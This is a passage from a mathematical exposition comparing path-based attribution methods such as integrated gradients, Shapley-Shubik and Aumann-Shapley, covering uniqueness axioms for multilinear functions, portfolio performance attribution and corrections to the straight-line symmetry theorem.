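The mixed partial derivative is $2x_1$, so the interaction is strongest on the right of the square. Its integral over the whole square is 1, which is the difference between what $x_2$ gets under the two orders. The triangle below the diagonal contains ⅔ of this total, so $x_2$ gets ⅔ less on the straight line than when $x_1$ moves first. The triangle above the diagonal contains the other ⅓, so $x_2$ gets ⅓ more on the straight line than when it moves first itself. Averaging the two orders gives $x_2$ the midpoint between these extremes, wherever the interaction lies. Here the average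 gives $x_2$ ⅙ more than the straight line does, which is half the difference between the triangles.

In *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) derive both methods' contributions to a term of this form for any starting and final values. Subtracting their formulas shows that the two methods' results always differ by $(s_1 - r_1)^2(s_2 - r_2)/6$. Halving the changes in both inputs makes this difference an eighth as large.

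### How far apart two paths can be

If $\partial_{12} f$ never changes sign in the box between $r$ and $s$, every monotone path gives contributions between those from the two orders. The same holds with more variables. When all of them rise and strengthen one another's effects, a variable's contribution is smallest if it moves first and largest if it moves last.

In the import example, this puts the quantity's contribution between 1 and 18, the price's between 44 and 82.5, and the exchange rate's between 2 and 30. The derivatives at the starting and final values gave the same figures, because spending is linear in each variable separately. The quantity's contribution therefore depends heavily on the path, but management can say, without choosing a path, that the price accounts for more than half of the rise of 86.

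If the interaction changes sign, the two orders can agree with each other but disagree with the straight line. Take $f = (x_1 - x_1^2)\,x_2$, with both variables going from 0 to 1. Each order gives zero to both variables, while the straight line gives $-\tfrac16$ to $x_1$ and $\tfrac16$ to $x_2$. The interaction is positive in the left half of the square and negative in the right half, so it cancels over the whole square but not over the triangle on either side of the straight line.

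*A Mathematical Theory of Ranking* (2026), which explains why one item scores higher than another, extends the area formula to any number of variables. The region between two paths becomes a surface, and the difference in $x_i$'s contribution between the paths depends only on the mixed partial derivatives that involve $x_i$. In $x_1^2 + x_2x_3$, for example, the path affects the contributions of $x_2$ and $x_3$ but not that of $x_1$. The paper also proves the converse of the separable case for smooth functions on a box. If no variable's contribution depends on the path, the function is additively separable.

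Path dependence causes inconsistencies between pairs of items in a ranking. Suppose the score is $x_1x_2$ and items A, B and C are at $(0, 0)$, $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$. On the straight line from A to C, each variable accounts for half of C's lead. But B scores the same as A, and $x_2$ accounts for all of C's lead over B, so $x_1$ accounts for none of C's lead over A when these two comparisons are added. The discrepancy of ½ equals the area of the triangle ABC.

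### When Aumann-Shapley and Shapley-Shubik agree

Sun and Sundararajan prove that, for a smooth function, the straight line and the average over all orders give the same contributions for all starting and final values exactly when the function is the sum of a multilinear function and an additively separable one.

The separable part is already settled. For the multilinear part, we can draw a random order by giving each variable an independent switching time, uniform between 0 and 1. Suppose $x_i$ switches at time $t$. Each other variable has already switched with probability $t$, so its average value is $r_j + t(s_j - r_j)$, which is its value on the straight line at time $t$. The effect of switching $x_i$ is a sum of products of different variables, and because the switching times are independent, the average of each product is the product of the averages. The average effect is therefore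 the same as on the straight line.

The argument fails for $x_1^2x_2$ because the average of a square is not generally the square of the average. When $x_2$ switches at time $t$, $x_1^2$ is 1 with probability $t$ and 0 otherwise, so its average is $t$. On the straight line, $x_1^2$ is $t^2$ at time $t$. Averaging over all times gives the table's ½ for the first case and ⅓ for the straight line.

The converse uses the area formula. With two variables, the Shapley-Shubik contribution is midway between the contributions from the two orders, so if the methods always agree, the diagonal of every rectangle must divide its interaction equally. If we cut a rectangle into four equal quarters, the diagonal also halves the interaction in the lower left and upper right quarters. Subtracting those two quarters shows that the upper left and lower right quarters must contain the same amount of interaction.

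Any small rectangle thus contains as much interaction as its copy one width to the right and one height down. Repeating this step with ever smaller rectangles shows that $\partial_{12} f$ is the same at a point and at any other point below it and to its right. Any two points have a third that lies below and to the right of both, so $\partial_{12} f$ is a constant $c$. The function $f - c\,x_1x_2$ then has no interaction, so it is additively separable. With more variables, the same argument applies to each pair while the others stay fixed.

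The theorem concerns all pairs of endpoints together, so the methods can still agree by coincidence for a particular pair. For the change in $x_1^2x_2 + x_1x_2^2$ from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, both methods give 1 to each variable because the variables are interchangeable.

Ward, Kamkar and Budzik (2020), in *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms*, prove a narrower result, for separable functions plus products of two variables. Their proof pairs each order with its reverse. The two routes lie on opposite sides of the straight line and their deviations from it cancel, so averaging one pair gives the straight-line contributions. One pair is not enough for a product of three variables. In the import example, averaging the order (quantity, price, exchange rate) with its reverse gives contributions of 9.5, 60.5 and 16, whereas the straight line gives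 8.58, 62.33 and 15.08. Only the average over all six orders matches the straight-line values.

### The smaller of two numbers

The methods can give very different answers even for a function as simple as $\min(x_1, x_2)$. Suppose a workshop makes bicycles from $x_1$ frames and $x_2$ pairs of wheels, counted in thousands, and its stocks grow from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 3)$. It can then make one thousand bicycles. The straight line attributes all of them to the frames, while Shapley-Shubik attributes half to the frames and half to the wheels.

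All the interaction in this function lies on the line $x_1 = x_2$, where the function has a kink. The straight path to $(1, 3)$ stays above that line, as does the route on which the wheels arrive first. The region between these two routes contains no interaction, so they give the same answer, with everything going to the frames. The route on which the frames arrive first goes below the line and gives everything to the wheels. Shapley-Shubik averages the results of the two orders.

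One argument for the straight line is that frames are the bottleneck all along it. An extra frame would allow another bicycle but an extra pair of wheels would not, which is why Sundararajan and colleagues call $x_1$ the critical variable. The intermediate stocks on the straight line are also more natural if the parts arrive together in a fixed ratio, whereas the Shapley-Shubik calculation considers a workshop with a thousand frames and no wheels.

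One argument for an equal split is that the workshop needed both frames and wheels to make any bicycles, so the two parts were equally necessary. The equal split is also much more stable. If the final stocks of frames and wheels are 1 and 1.01, the straight line attributes the whole increase to the frames, but if they are 1 and 0.99, it attributes none of it to them. Under the straight line, an input's contribution can also fall when its final value rises, as happened with the two resistors. With the wheels ending at 1, raising the final number of frames from 0.9 to 1.1 cuts the frames' contribution from 0.9 to 0, whereas under Shapley-Shubik it rises from 0.45 to 0.5.

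Sundararajan and Najmi give an example that supports using the straight line when the variables are amounts of the same thing. The function is $(x_1 + x_2)^3$, and the variables go from zero to 5 and 1. The straight line divides the total of 216 in the ratio 5 to 1, as 180 and 36. Shapley-Shubik divides it as 170 and 46, which assigns more per unit to the smaller amount even though the function depends only on the sum.

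They also discuss the minimum of two variables whose final values are 5 and 1, but they print the wrong Shapley-Shubik contributions, 2.5 and −1.5. Their own definition gives ½ to each variable, and no contribution can be negative here because the minimum never falls when either variable rises.

Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between the two answers for the minimum "somewhat subjective", but it is easier once we know what the workshop wants to find out. The straight-line answer is more useful to a manager deciding what to order next, while the equal split is more useful to someone settling a dispute between two suppliers who each say the bicycles depended on their parts.

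### Experiments on path choice

Sundararajan and colleagues also suspected that switching variables one at a time would cause problems in neural networks, because it mixes parts of the input with parts of the baseline and may produce inputs unlike the training data. Ward and colleagues tested this concern on a small artificial dataset with two features and two classes. They drew 300 points around $(0, 0)$ and 300 around $(1, 1)$, stretched along the diagonal so that the features were strongly correlated, and trained a classifier made of many randomised decision trees.

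For 20 points on the diagonal, they computed Shapley-Shubik contributions and straight-line contributions, averaged over the 600 points as starting values. Since the output of a decision tree jumps, they used Generalized Integrated Gradients, a version of the straight-line method that can handle such jumps. They repeated the experiment after adding training points spread evenly over the wider region, without using these as starting values:

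| Points added | Feature 1 relative to feature 2, Shapley-Shubik | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About equal | About equal |
| 25 | Begins to favour feature 1 | Smaller shift |
| 100 | More than 2 times at most | Little further change |
| 200 | Up to 6 times | Fairly stable |

Ward and colleagues attribute the difference to the paths. The two orders pass through the corners near $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, where the classifier has little data and its predictions change as new points arrive. The straight line runs through the region that the original 600 points cover. They recommend Shapley-Shubik where switching a feature completely makes sense, and the straight line where gradual change makes sense or when in doubt. They do not declare either method better in general.

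Their formula for the true class probabilities suggests a different reading of the table. The probability of class 2 is practically 0 at $(0, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and practically 1 at $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, so both orders give the whole change between $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ to feature 1. On the straight line, nearly all of the change happens around the middle, where the two features matter equally, so each gets about half. As the classifier learned the probabilities in the corners, the Shapley-Shubik contributions moved towards their correct values for the true function. The straight-line contributions were stable because they do not depend on the corners $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$, which is an advantage only if those corners are irrelevant to the user's question.

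Feng, Zhou and colleagues at Wells Fargo compared the two methods on ReLU networks. They trained the networks on 10,000 simulated cases and explained 100 test points, starting from the middle of the range. One target function was additively separable, so any disagreement had to come from interactions that the network had wrongly learned, and the differences were not substantial. The other target included $0.5\,x_3x_4^2$ and $2\max(x_5, x_6)$, and the methods did not disagree much more about the network than about the true function. They call the differences "not excessively big" overall and conclude that users can choose the more convenient method. They themselves prefer Shapley-Shubik because it also works for decision trees.

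That summary leaves out a large difference between the two terms. All the variables ranged from −1 to 2 and started at 0.5, so by the formula for the gap, the methods can differ by at most about 0.28 on the term with the square, but by 1.5 on the term with the maximum. If $x_5$ and $x_6$ both end close to 2, the straight line gives the term's whole rise of 3 to whichever is slightly larger, while Shapley-Shubik gives about 1.5 to each. Feng, Zhou and colleagues also drew their variables independently, so their networks had training data in the corners, unlike the original classifier of Ward and colleagues.

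Both studies used simulated data and small models, and there is little direct evidence on larger models. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six explanation methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings of the features. But those methods differ in much more than their paths. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that the choice of path significantly affects the quality of explanations, but this result does not show how much each feature's contribution changes with the path.

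Anyone who can run a model can roughly check how much the path matters for a particular prediction. The check compares the effect of switching each variable while all the others are at their starting values with the effect of switching it while they are at their final values. This takes about two evaluations of the model per variable. A large gap between the two effects proves that the path matters for that variable, but the path can also matter when the gap is small. In the problem that Ward and colleagues designed, the two effects are practically equal for the true function, and the straight line still gives a different answer.

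## The unique answer for multilinear functions

A multilinear function is a sum of products in which no variable appears to a power above one, such as quantity times price times exchange rate. The straight line and the average over all orders give the same contributions for multilinear functions, and for sums of a multilinear and an additively separable function. Sun and Sundararajan prove that this is the only method that satisfies their axioms on these functions. The axioms are additivity, the dummy axiom, conditional nonnegativity, affine scale invariance and anonymity. Affine scale invariance requires that contributions stay the same when we change a variable's units or zero point. Anonymity requires that relabelling the variables only relabels the contributions.

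The remaining method is easy to describe. In the import example, let $u$, $v$ and $w$ be the fractions of their changes that the quantity, the price and the exchange rate have completed. Spending is then

$$(4 + u)(1 + 11v)(1 + 0.5w) = 4 + u + 44v + 2w + 11uv + 0.5uw + 22vw + 5.5uvw.$$

The method divides each term equally among the variables in it. The exchange rate gets all of the 2, half of the 0.5, half of the 22 and a third of the 5.5, for a total of 15.08. So the axioms determine how to divide the 39 that comes from variables changing together.

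### Every method becomes an average of switching orders

A multilinear function is linear in each variable when the others are held fixed, so its values at the corners of the box between $r$ and $s$ determine it everywhere. The corners form a grid like the one for Ann's and Bob's deliveries, with a single step per variable. Sun and Sundararajan show that the only methods satisfying additivity, the local dummy axiom and conditional nonnegativity are weighted averages over the orders in which the variables can switch. The weights may still depend on the endpoints.

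We already know that the contribution of $x_i$ depends on $f$ only through $\partial_i f$. This derivative is multilinear in the other variables, so its values at the corners of the box determine it. Each corner value is the change in $f$ along one edge of the box, divided by $s_i - r_i$. The contribution of $x_i$ is therefore a weighted sum of the changes in $f$ along the edges where $x_i$ changes.

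The weights cannot be negative. For each of these edges, there is a multilinear function that rises with $x_i$ along that edge and is flat along all the parallel ones. This function never decreases in $x_i$ anywhere in the box, so by conditional nonnegativity the weight on the edge is at least zero. The weights also balance at each corner other than $r$ and $s$. The multilinear function that is 1 at that corner and 0 at the others has zero total change from $r$ to $s$, so by completeness the weights on the edges into the corner have the same sum as those on the edges out of it. The weights are thus a flow from $r$ to $s$, and a flow on a grid splits into routes, which here are switching orders.

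Sun and Sundararajan use linear algebra instead, and their proof counts the freedom that remains. If $k$ variables change, the flow has $k2^{k-1} - 2^k + 1$ free weights, which is 1 for two variables, 5 for three and 17 for four. For $x_1x_2$, let $w$ be the weight on the order in which $x_1$ switches first. Every method that satisfies the axioms so far gives

$$z_1 = (s_1 - r_1)\,[\,w r_2 + (1 - w) s_2\,], \qquad z_2 = (s_2 - r_2)\,[\,w s_1 + (1 - w) r_1\,].$$

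Path methods satisfy these axioms, so a single weight $w$ determines their contributions for multilinear functions of two variables, even when the path is curved. Along the curve $x_2 = x_1^2$ from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, $x_1$ gets ⅓ of the change in $x_1x_2$, so $w$ is ⅔. The same weight gives the curve's contributions for every other multilinear function of two variables. For $x_1^2x_2$, which is not multilinear, each variable gets ½ along the curve, but the weighted orders give ⅓ to $x_1$ and ⅔ to $x_2$.

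For more variables, we can find suitable weights by a random draw. We independently draw a number between 0 and 1 for each variable, and switch the variable when the path has completed that fraction of the variable's change. The probabilities of the resulting orders are the weights. In the import example, the serial path gives the same result as a weighted average with about 71% of the weight on the order (exchange rate, quantity, price), 24% on (quantity, exchange rate, price) and 5% on the other four orders together. We can therefore compute the result of any monotone path from spending at the eight corners alone.

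### How the last two axioms fix the weights

Nothing so far prevents the weights from changing abruptly with the endpoints. Sun and Sundararajan wanted some kind of continuity, and chose affine scale invariance because it has a natural meaning of its own. If every variable rises, we can choose new units and zero points so that each one goes from 0 to 1. This turns all such pairs of endpoints into the same pair, so they must have the same weights. Anonymity then makes the weights on all orders equal, or at least equivalent to equal weights. For $x_1x_2$, it gives $w = ½$.

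The published argument has a gap because its definition of affine scale invariance allows only positive scale factors, which never turn a rise into a fall. A method that switches all the rising variables before the falling ones, averaging over the orders within each group, also satisfies all five axioms as stated. If $x_1$ goes from 1 to 2 and $x_2$ from 2 to 1, this method divides the change of zero in $x_1x_2$ into 2 and −2, while equal weights give 1.5 and −1.5.

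We can fix this by letting affine scale invariance cover reversed scales too, such as measuring a tank by its empty space instead of the water in it. The straight line and the average over all orders both satisfy this stronger axiom. The import example doesn't need the fix, because all three variables rise.

### What happens without each axiom

Leaving out some of the axioms lets in other methods, often with very different results for the import example:

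| Axiom left out | A method that then qualifies | Quantity | Price | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Equal weights on all orders | 8.58 | 62.33 | 15.08 |
| Additivity | Switch the variable with the largest separate effect first | 18 | 44 | 24 |
| Affine scale invariance | Serial | 2.10 | 81.23 | 2.67 |
| Anonymity | A fixed order: quantity, price, exchange rate | 1 | 55 | 30 |
| Dummy and conditional nonnegativity | Equal shares of the total | 28.67 | 28.67 | 28.67 |

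The last row leaves out two axioms because leaving out only one of them changes nothing. Conditional nonnegativity and additivity together imply the dummy axiom. This follows from comparing the contributions to $f$ and $-f$, as in the proof for a variable that does not change.

We can also prove uniqueness without conditional nonnegativity, with a short argument much like Shapley's 1953 argument for cooperative games. We rescale every changing variable to run from 0 to 1 and expand the function as we did for spending. By additivity, we can divide each term separately. Variables outside the term get zero by the dummy axiom, and those inside it get equal amounts by anonymity, because they are interchangeable.

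The argument needs one more step when a variable does not change. We can measure that variable from its fixed value, so that it stays at zero. Changing its unit can then double any term that contains it without altering the endpoints. The contributions to that term stay the same by affine scale invariance but double by additivity, so they are zero.

Conditional nonnegativity still matters for the theorem about switching orders, because without it some orders could get negative weights. Once anonymity makes the weights equal, they are positive even without conditional nonnegativity.

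### Formulas for two and three factors, and an algorithm for more

For $f = x_1x_2$, each variable's contribution is its change times the average of the other variable's two values:

$$z_1 = (s_1 - r_1)\,\frac{r_2 + s_2}{2}, \qquad z_2 = (s_2 - r_2)\,\frac{r_1 + s_1}{2}.$$

For $f = x_1x_2x_3$,

$$z_1 = (s_1 - r_1)\,\frac{2r_2r_3 + r_2s_3 + s_2r_3 + 2s_2s_3}{6},$$

and the other two formulas follow by swapping the labels. Of the six orders, $x_1$ switches first in two, when the other variables still have their starting values, and last in two, when both have their final values. In each of the remaining two orders, exactly one of the others has switched.

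With $n$ factors, the corresponding formula has $2^{n-1}$ products, or 524,288 for twenty factors. Sun and Sundararajan avoid listing them by using dynamic programming, which stores the results of short calculations and uses them to build longer ones. The weight on a product depends only on how many of the other variables have switched, so the algorithm needs only the sum of the products with no switched variables, the sum of those with one, and so on.

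To find the exchange rate's contribution in the import example, we bring in the quantity and then the price:

| Variables included | None switched | One switched | Both switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | | |
| Quantity (4 → 5) | 4 | 5 | |
| Quantity and price (1 → 12) | 4 | 53 | 60 |

To get each new entry, multiply the entry above by the new variable's starting value, multiply the entry above and to the left by its final value, and add the two. The 53, for instance, is 1 × 5 + 12 × 4. The sum with $k$ switched variables has weight $k!\,(n-1-k)!/n!$, so the weights here are ⅓, ⅙ and ⅓, and the weighted total is

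$$\frac{2 \cdot 4 + 53 + 2 \cdot 60}{6} = \frac{181}{6} = 30.17.$$

Multiplying by the exchange rate's change of 0.5 gives 15.08.

For one contribution to a product of twenty factors, the table has about 200 entries. The running time grows with the square of the number of variables, and the algorithm needs only the latest row in memory. For a sum of products, we run the algorithm once per term and add the results, so the running time is proportional to the number of terms.

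Some multilinear functions have many terms. Sun and Sundararajan give the example of an online shop whose expected sales are a sum over all the routes visitors can take to the checkout page. The term for each route is the number of visitors who start on its first page multiplied by the probabilities of following each of its links. A site with ten layers of three pages, where every page links to all the pages in the next layer and all visitors start in the first layer, has 59,049 routes.

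In that case, integrating along the straight line is better. The term for each route is a product of eleven variables, so the derivatives along the line are polynomials of degree at most ten. Six Gauss-Legendre points therefore give the exact contributions. A program can compute the gradient at each point by working through the links layer by layer, without listing the routes.

### Dividing a portfolio's performance

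A portfolio's return is the weight of each market or asset class times its return, summed over all of them. To explain why a fund did better or worse than its benchmark, analysts usually compute three terms for each market. The allocation term is the change in weight times the benchmark return, and the selection term is the change in return times the benchmark weight. The third term is the product of the two changes. Sun and Sundararajan remark that it is included for completeness and gives no insight. The two-factor formula replaces the three terms with two contributions, each including half of the third term.

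Moehle, Boyd and Ang (2021), in *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value*, work through a textbook case in which the benchmark returned 6.4% and the fund 8.3%. Their text swaps the fund's and the benchmark's weights, but their results fit the weights below. All the effects are in percentage points:

| | Weight | Return | Allocation | Selection | Leftover | Allocation with half | Selection with half |
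|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 40% → 40% | 10% → 20% | 0 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Japan | 20% → 30% | −4% → −5% | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.45 | −0.25 |
| US | 40% → 30% | 8% → 6% | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0.2 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Total | | | −1.2 | 3.0 | 0.1 | −1.15 | 3.05 |

A common alternative switches the weights first, which gives the entire leftover to selection, for a total of 3.1. According to Moehle and colleagues, its defenders argue that managers often decide how much to invest in each market before they choose the stocks. This is a serious objection to anonymity, which Sun and Sundararajan adopt because they see no reason in advance to treat variables differently. The order of the decisions may be such a reason. The fixed order describes what happened if a committee sets the weights and analysts then pick stocks within them, but equal treatment is easier to defend if the two decisions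 affect each other.

The leftover may also be worth reporting separately. The US figure of 0.2 is positive because the fund held less of the market in which its stock picks did badly, and halving it hides this. Bacon and Wright's course text for performance analysts covers the advantages and disadvantages of an interaction effect.

That text also covers the Brinson-Fachler model, which shows a limit of the uniqueness theorem. The model subtracts the benchmark's overall return, 6.4%, from each market's return before computing the allocation terms. The allocation total does not change, because the weights add up to 100% in both portfolios. But with half of the leftover included, Japan's allocation contribution goes from −0.45 to −1.09 and the US's from −0.7 to −0.06, so most of the negative contribution moves from the US to Japan.

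This doesn't contradict the theorem, since subtracting 6.4% from every return changes the function. The old and new functions differ by a constant only when the weights add up to 100%, and a method that moves the variables separately also evaluates the function at weights that don't. When the inputs are constrained like this, several functions can describe the same quantity, and the axioms give one answer for each function. Brinson-Fachler seems the better choice for judging single countries, because money for Japanese shares has to come from somewhere else in the fund.

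In the textbook case the leftover is 0.1, but with more decisions it can be much larger than the result. Moehle and colleagues also simulate a fund with seven features that can be on or off, including five return forecasts and a limit on risk. The fund's risk (how far it may stray from the benchmark) is 0.1% with everything off and 2.0% with everything on. Adding the effects of turning on each feature alone to the initial 0.1% gives 14.7%, while using the effects of turning off each feature alone gives −1.0%. Averaging each feature's effect over all orders gives the correct total of 2.0%, but requires 128 simulations.

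No formula for this risk is obviously multilinear, but the theorem still applies because exactly one multilinear function matches any given set of values at the corners. Sun and Sundararajan credit Guillermo Owen with showing in 1972 that the straight-line method, applied to that function, gives the Shapley value of the corresponding cooperative game.

For on/off features, a 1985 theorem by H. P. Young, cited by Moehle and colleagues, replaces additivity with a condition on pairs of functions. If the effect of turning on a feature is at least as large in one function as in the other, whatever else is on, the feature's contribution must be at least as large too. Together with completeness and equal treatment of the features, this condition again leaves only the average over all orders. People who find it odd to divide a sum term by term may find Young's condition more convincing.

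### Bennet's division into prices and quantities

The two-factor formula is much older than the theorem. T. L. Bennet proposed it in 1920, in an article on measuring changes in the cost of living. Diewert (2005), in *Index Number Theory Using Differences Rather Than Ratios*, traces the division of a change in value into a price part and a quantity part to Bennet and to J. K. Montgomery, who also wrote in the 1920s. Balk and Zofío (2019), in *The Decompositions of Cost Variation*, state Bennet's formula for a firm that buys quantities $x$ of several inputs at prices $w$:

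$$w^1 \cdot x^1 - w^0 \cdot x^0 = \tfrac12 (x^0 + x^1) \cdot (w^1 - w^0) + \tfrac12 (w^0 + w^1) \cdot (x^1 - x^0).$$

The superscripts mark the two periods, and the dots mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The formula is the two-factor formula summed over the inputs, so the uniqueness theorem supports Bennet's choice with axioms that came later.

Balk and Zofío apply it to 31 Taiwanese banks, whose inputs are funds, labour and physical capital. Between 2006 and 2010, the banks' costs fell by an average of 6,459 million Taiwan dollars. Lower input prices reduced costs by 8,406 million, while larger quantities increased them by 1,946 million.

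Demographers also prefer divisions without a leftover. The US Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* divides the difference between two rates, such as poverty rates in two years, into main effects only, on the grounds that these are easier to interpret.

Montgomery's approach leads to a different answer. If the value of a product goes from $V_0$ to $V_1$, the contribution of a factor that goes from $r_i$ to $s_i$ is

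$$\frac{V_1 - V_0}{\ln(V_1/V_0)}\,\ln\frac{s_i}{r_i}.$$

These contributions also sum exactly to the change. They come from a path on which every variable grows at a constant percentage rate, so they satisfy additivity, both dummy axioms, conditional nonnegativity and anonymity for positive values. In the import example, they are 6.16 for the quantity, 68.64 for the price and 11.20 for the exchange rate.

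Changing the units does not affect these figures, because percentage growth stays the same. Moving the zero point changes them, so affine scale invariance excludes the method. That exclusion is convincing for temperatures but less so for prices and quantities, which have natural zeros. If an analyst requires only that the units not matter, the theorem does not rule out either Bennet's division or Montgomery's.

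### Why prove a theorem about a narrow class?

Theorems in cost sharing usually show that only one method satisfies certain axioms for all cost functions. Sun and Sundararajan point out that this may not help someone who already knows the function, because another method may violate an axiom only on functions that this person will never use.

Friedman and Moulin proved in 1999 that the Shapley-Shubik method is the only one that satisfies a list of axioms for all cost functions. One of these is monotonicity, which the straight-line method violates for two resistors in parallel. But if the cost is $x_1^2x_2$, the straight-line method assigns ⅔ of the total to $x_1$ and ⅓ to $x_2$, and both amounts grow with either demand. Shapley-Shubik assigns ½ to each. Both methods satisfy the whole list on this function, so a firm with this cost function can't use the general theorem to choose between them.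 A theorem about multilinear functions, however, rules out every other method on the functions it covers, and needs fewer axioms.

The same argument also works against the narrower theorem. A firm that knows its spending formula has only one function, but additivity is a condition on how a method treats different functions. The rule that switches the variable with the largest separate effect first doesn't violate additivity on the import example alone. The violation appears only when we compare the rule's answers for several functions. The axioms can exclude such rules only if the class contains enough functions, so the firm must still care to some extent about functions other than its own.

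The answer is not unique for smooth functions outside this class. The straight line and the average over all orders satisfy all five axioms for every smooth function but disagree for some endpoints, and any fixed mixture of the two also satisfies the axioms. The short argument fails here because it uses anonymity to divide a term among interchangeable variables, like those in $5.5uvw$, and the variables in $x_1^2x_2$ are not interchangeable.

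The axioms still limit the answer. For the change in $x_1^2x_2$ from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, they require the contribution of $x_1$ to be between ½ and ⅔. Any method that satisfies them is an average of monotone paths, and anonymity lets us average each path with its mirror image. The contribution of $x_1$ then equals the integral of the product $x_1x_2$ as the sum $x_1 + x_2$ goes from 0 to 2. For a given sum, the product is largest when the two variables are equal, and smallest when one of them is at an end of its range. The straight line therefore gives the highest contribution, ⅔, and switching one variable at a time gives the lowest, ½. Mixtures of the two methods give everything in between.

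Whether a function is multilinear can depend on how we measure its variables. The volume of a cylinder is its cross-sectional area times its length, which is multilinear, and if both start at zero, each gets half of the volume. If we describe the same cylinder by its radius and length, the volume is proportional to the radius squared times the length, which is not multilinear, and the straight-line path attributes ⅔ of the volume to the radius.

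Shapley-Shubik gives ½ in both cases, since it uses only the starting and final values of each variable. Sun and Sundararajan note that its result stays the same under any re-measurement that keeps values in the same order, not just under changes of unit and zero point. Someone who considers radius and area equally good measures can require this stronger invariance, which leaves ½ as the only answer.

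## Axioms that single out the straight-line path

When a function is not multilinear, the straight-line method is one of many that satisfy the axioms described so far. Its users often defend it by citing a 2017 theorem in which Sundararajan and colleagues stated that it is the only path method that preserves symmetry. Two variables are symmetric if swapping them doesn't change the function, as with $x_1$ and $x_2$ in any function of their sum. A method preserves symmetry if it gives equal contributions to symmetric variables that have the same starting value and the same final value.

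The theorem is false as stated. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn correct it by adding an axiom about units and zero points, and they give three other sets of axioms that single out the straight-line path.

### Why symmetry is not enough

Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ both go from 0 to 1 along a single monotone path that leaves the diagonal. The contribution of $x_1$ to the product $x_1x_2$ is the area under the path, so a path that stays on one side of the diagonal divides the product unequally. A path that crosses the diagonal may divide the product equally. For example, the path from $(0, 0)$ through $(½, 0)$ and $(½, 1)$ to $(1, 1)$ runs below the diagonal and then above it, and gives ½ to each variable.

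The proof therefore flattens the function everywhere except along one bend of the path. In this example, it can use $\min(x_1x_2, ¼)$, which is still symmetric but stops rising when the path reaches $(½, ½)$. Before that point, $x_1$ moves while $x_2$ is 0 and receives no credit, then $x_2$ moves while $x_1$ is ½ and receives credit for the whole ¼. A similar function exists for every bend, so two variables with the same starting and ending values must stay equal along the whole path.

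Lerma and Lucas proved this part rigorously, but it does not require the path to be straight in general. The axiom constrains two variables only if they share both a starting value and a final value. In the import example, the price and the exchange rate both start at 1 but end at 12 and 1.5, and the quantity starts at 4, so the axiom allows every path. In a photograph with an all-black baseline, it applies only to pixels of equal brightness.

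Their counterexample bends the straight line by an amount that depends on how far apart the two variables' endpoints are. For two rising variables, the path is

$$\gamma_i(t) = r_i + t(s_i - r_i) - t(1-t)D, \qquad D = (r_1 - r_2)^2 + (s_1 - s_2)^2.$$

If both variables start at the same value and end at the same value, $D$ is zero and the path is straight. From $(0, 0)$ to $(1, ½)$, $D$ is ¼ and the path is curved. This curved path divides the product's change of ½ into 0.229 and 0.271, whereas the straight line gives each variable 0.25.

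Lerma and Lucas describe these paths as monotone, but they are monotone only if $D$ is no larger than the change in either variable. On the path from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 3)$, for example, $D$ is 4, and $x_1$ first falls to about −0.56. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use a different path, $\gamma_i(t) = r_i + (s_i - r_i)\,t^{(s_i - r_i)^2}$, which never reverses. This path divides the same change of ½ into 0.4 and 0.1.

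Nobody would choose either path in practice, and Lerma and Lucas admit that theirs is artificial. But the serial path, which economists had studied long before 2017, is also a counterexample. Its variables move at equal speed until each reaches its final value, so two with the same endpoints always move together. Koster (1998) describes the path's corners in *Multi-Service Serial Cost Sharing*. If three users demand 1, 2 and 4 units of water, the path runs straight from $(0, 0, 0)$ to $(1, 1, 1)$, then to $(1, 2, 2)$, and finally to $(1, 2, 4)$.

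For a photograph with a black baseline, the straight line brightens every pixel in proportion to its final brightness, so each intermediate picture is a dim copy of the original. The serial path brightens all the pixels at the same speed, so the darkest ones reach their final brightness first. Both paths preserve symmetry, but they can give different contributions.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also tried a stronger symmetry axiom, under which swapping the endpoints of two interchangeable variables must swap their contributions. This axiom applies even if the variables have different endpoints. It does not single out the straight-line path either, because they found a method that satisfies it but leaves the straight line only for one pair of endpoints and its mirror image. The serial path also satisfies the axiom because it treats all variables alike.

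### Requiring every route to have the same shape

Affine scale invariance requires the contributions to stay the same when we replace a variable $x_i$ with $cx_i + d$, where $c$ is not zero, and rewrite the function to match. Converting a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius is one such change. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn allow $c$ to be negative, which reverses the scale, but Sun and Sundararajan's definition does not.

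If a method uses a single path for each pair of endpoints, this axiom makes all the paths stretched copies of one another. Suppose every variable changes between $r$ and $s$. Exactly one change of scales makes every variable start at 0 and end at 1. The contributions between $r$ and $s$ must therefore equal those of the rescaled function between $(0, \dots, 0)$ and $(1, \dots, 1)$, which the method computes along its path across the unit cube. Stretching that path to fit $r$ and $s$ gives the same contributions. Friedman found a similar result in cost sharing, where scale-invariant paths generate all the scale-invariant methods.

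The repaired theorem states that the straight-line method is the only single monotone path method that satisfies both symmetry preservation and affine scale invariance. On the unit cube, all the variables start at the same value and end at the same value, so symmetry preservation applies to every pair. The variables must therefore stay equal along the path, which makes it the diagonal. Affine scale invariance makes the other paths stretched copies of the diagonal, so they are also straight lines. A variable that does not change stays fixed because the path is monotone.

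The serial path fails the new axiom because its contributions to the rise in spending depend on the unit of price. This matters less when several users share a water supply, since an accountant who switches from litres to gallons will do so for every user, and the serial shares will not change. There is also no obvious reason to measure the brightness of different pixels in different units. But some programmers rescale each input by its own standard deviation before training a network, and serial contributions would then depend on that choice.

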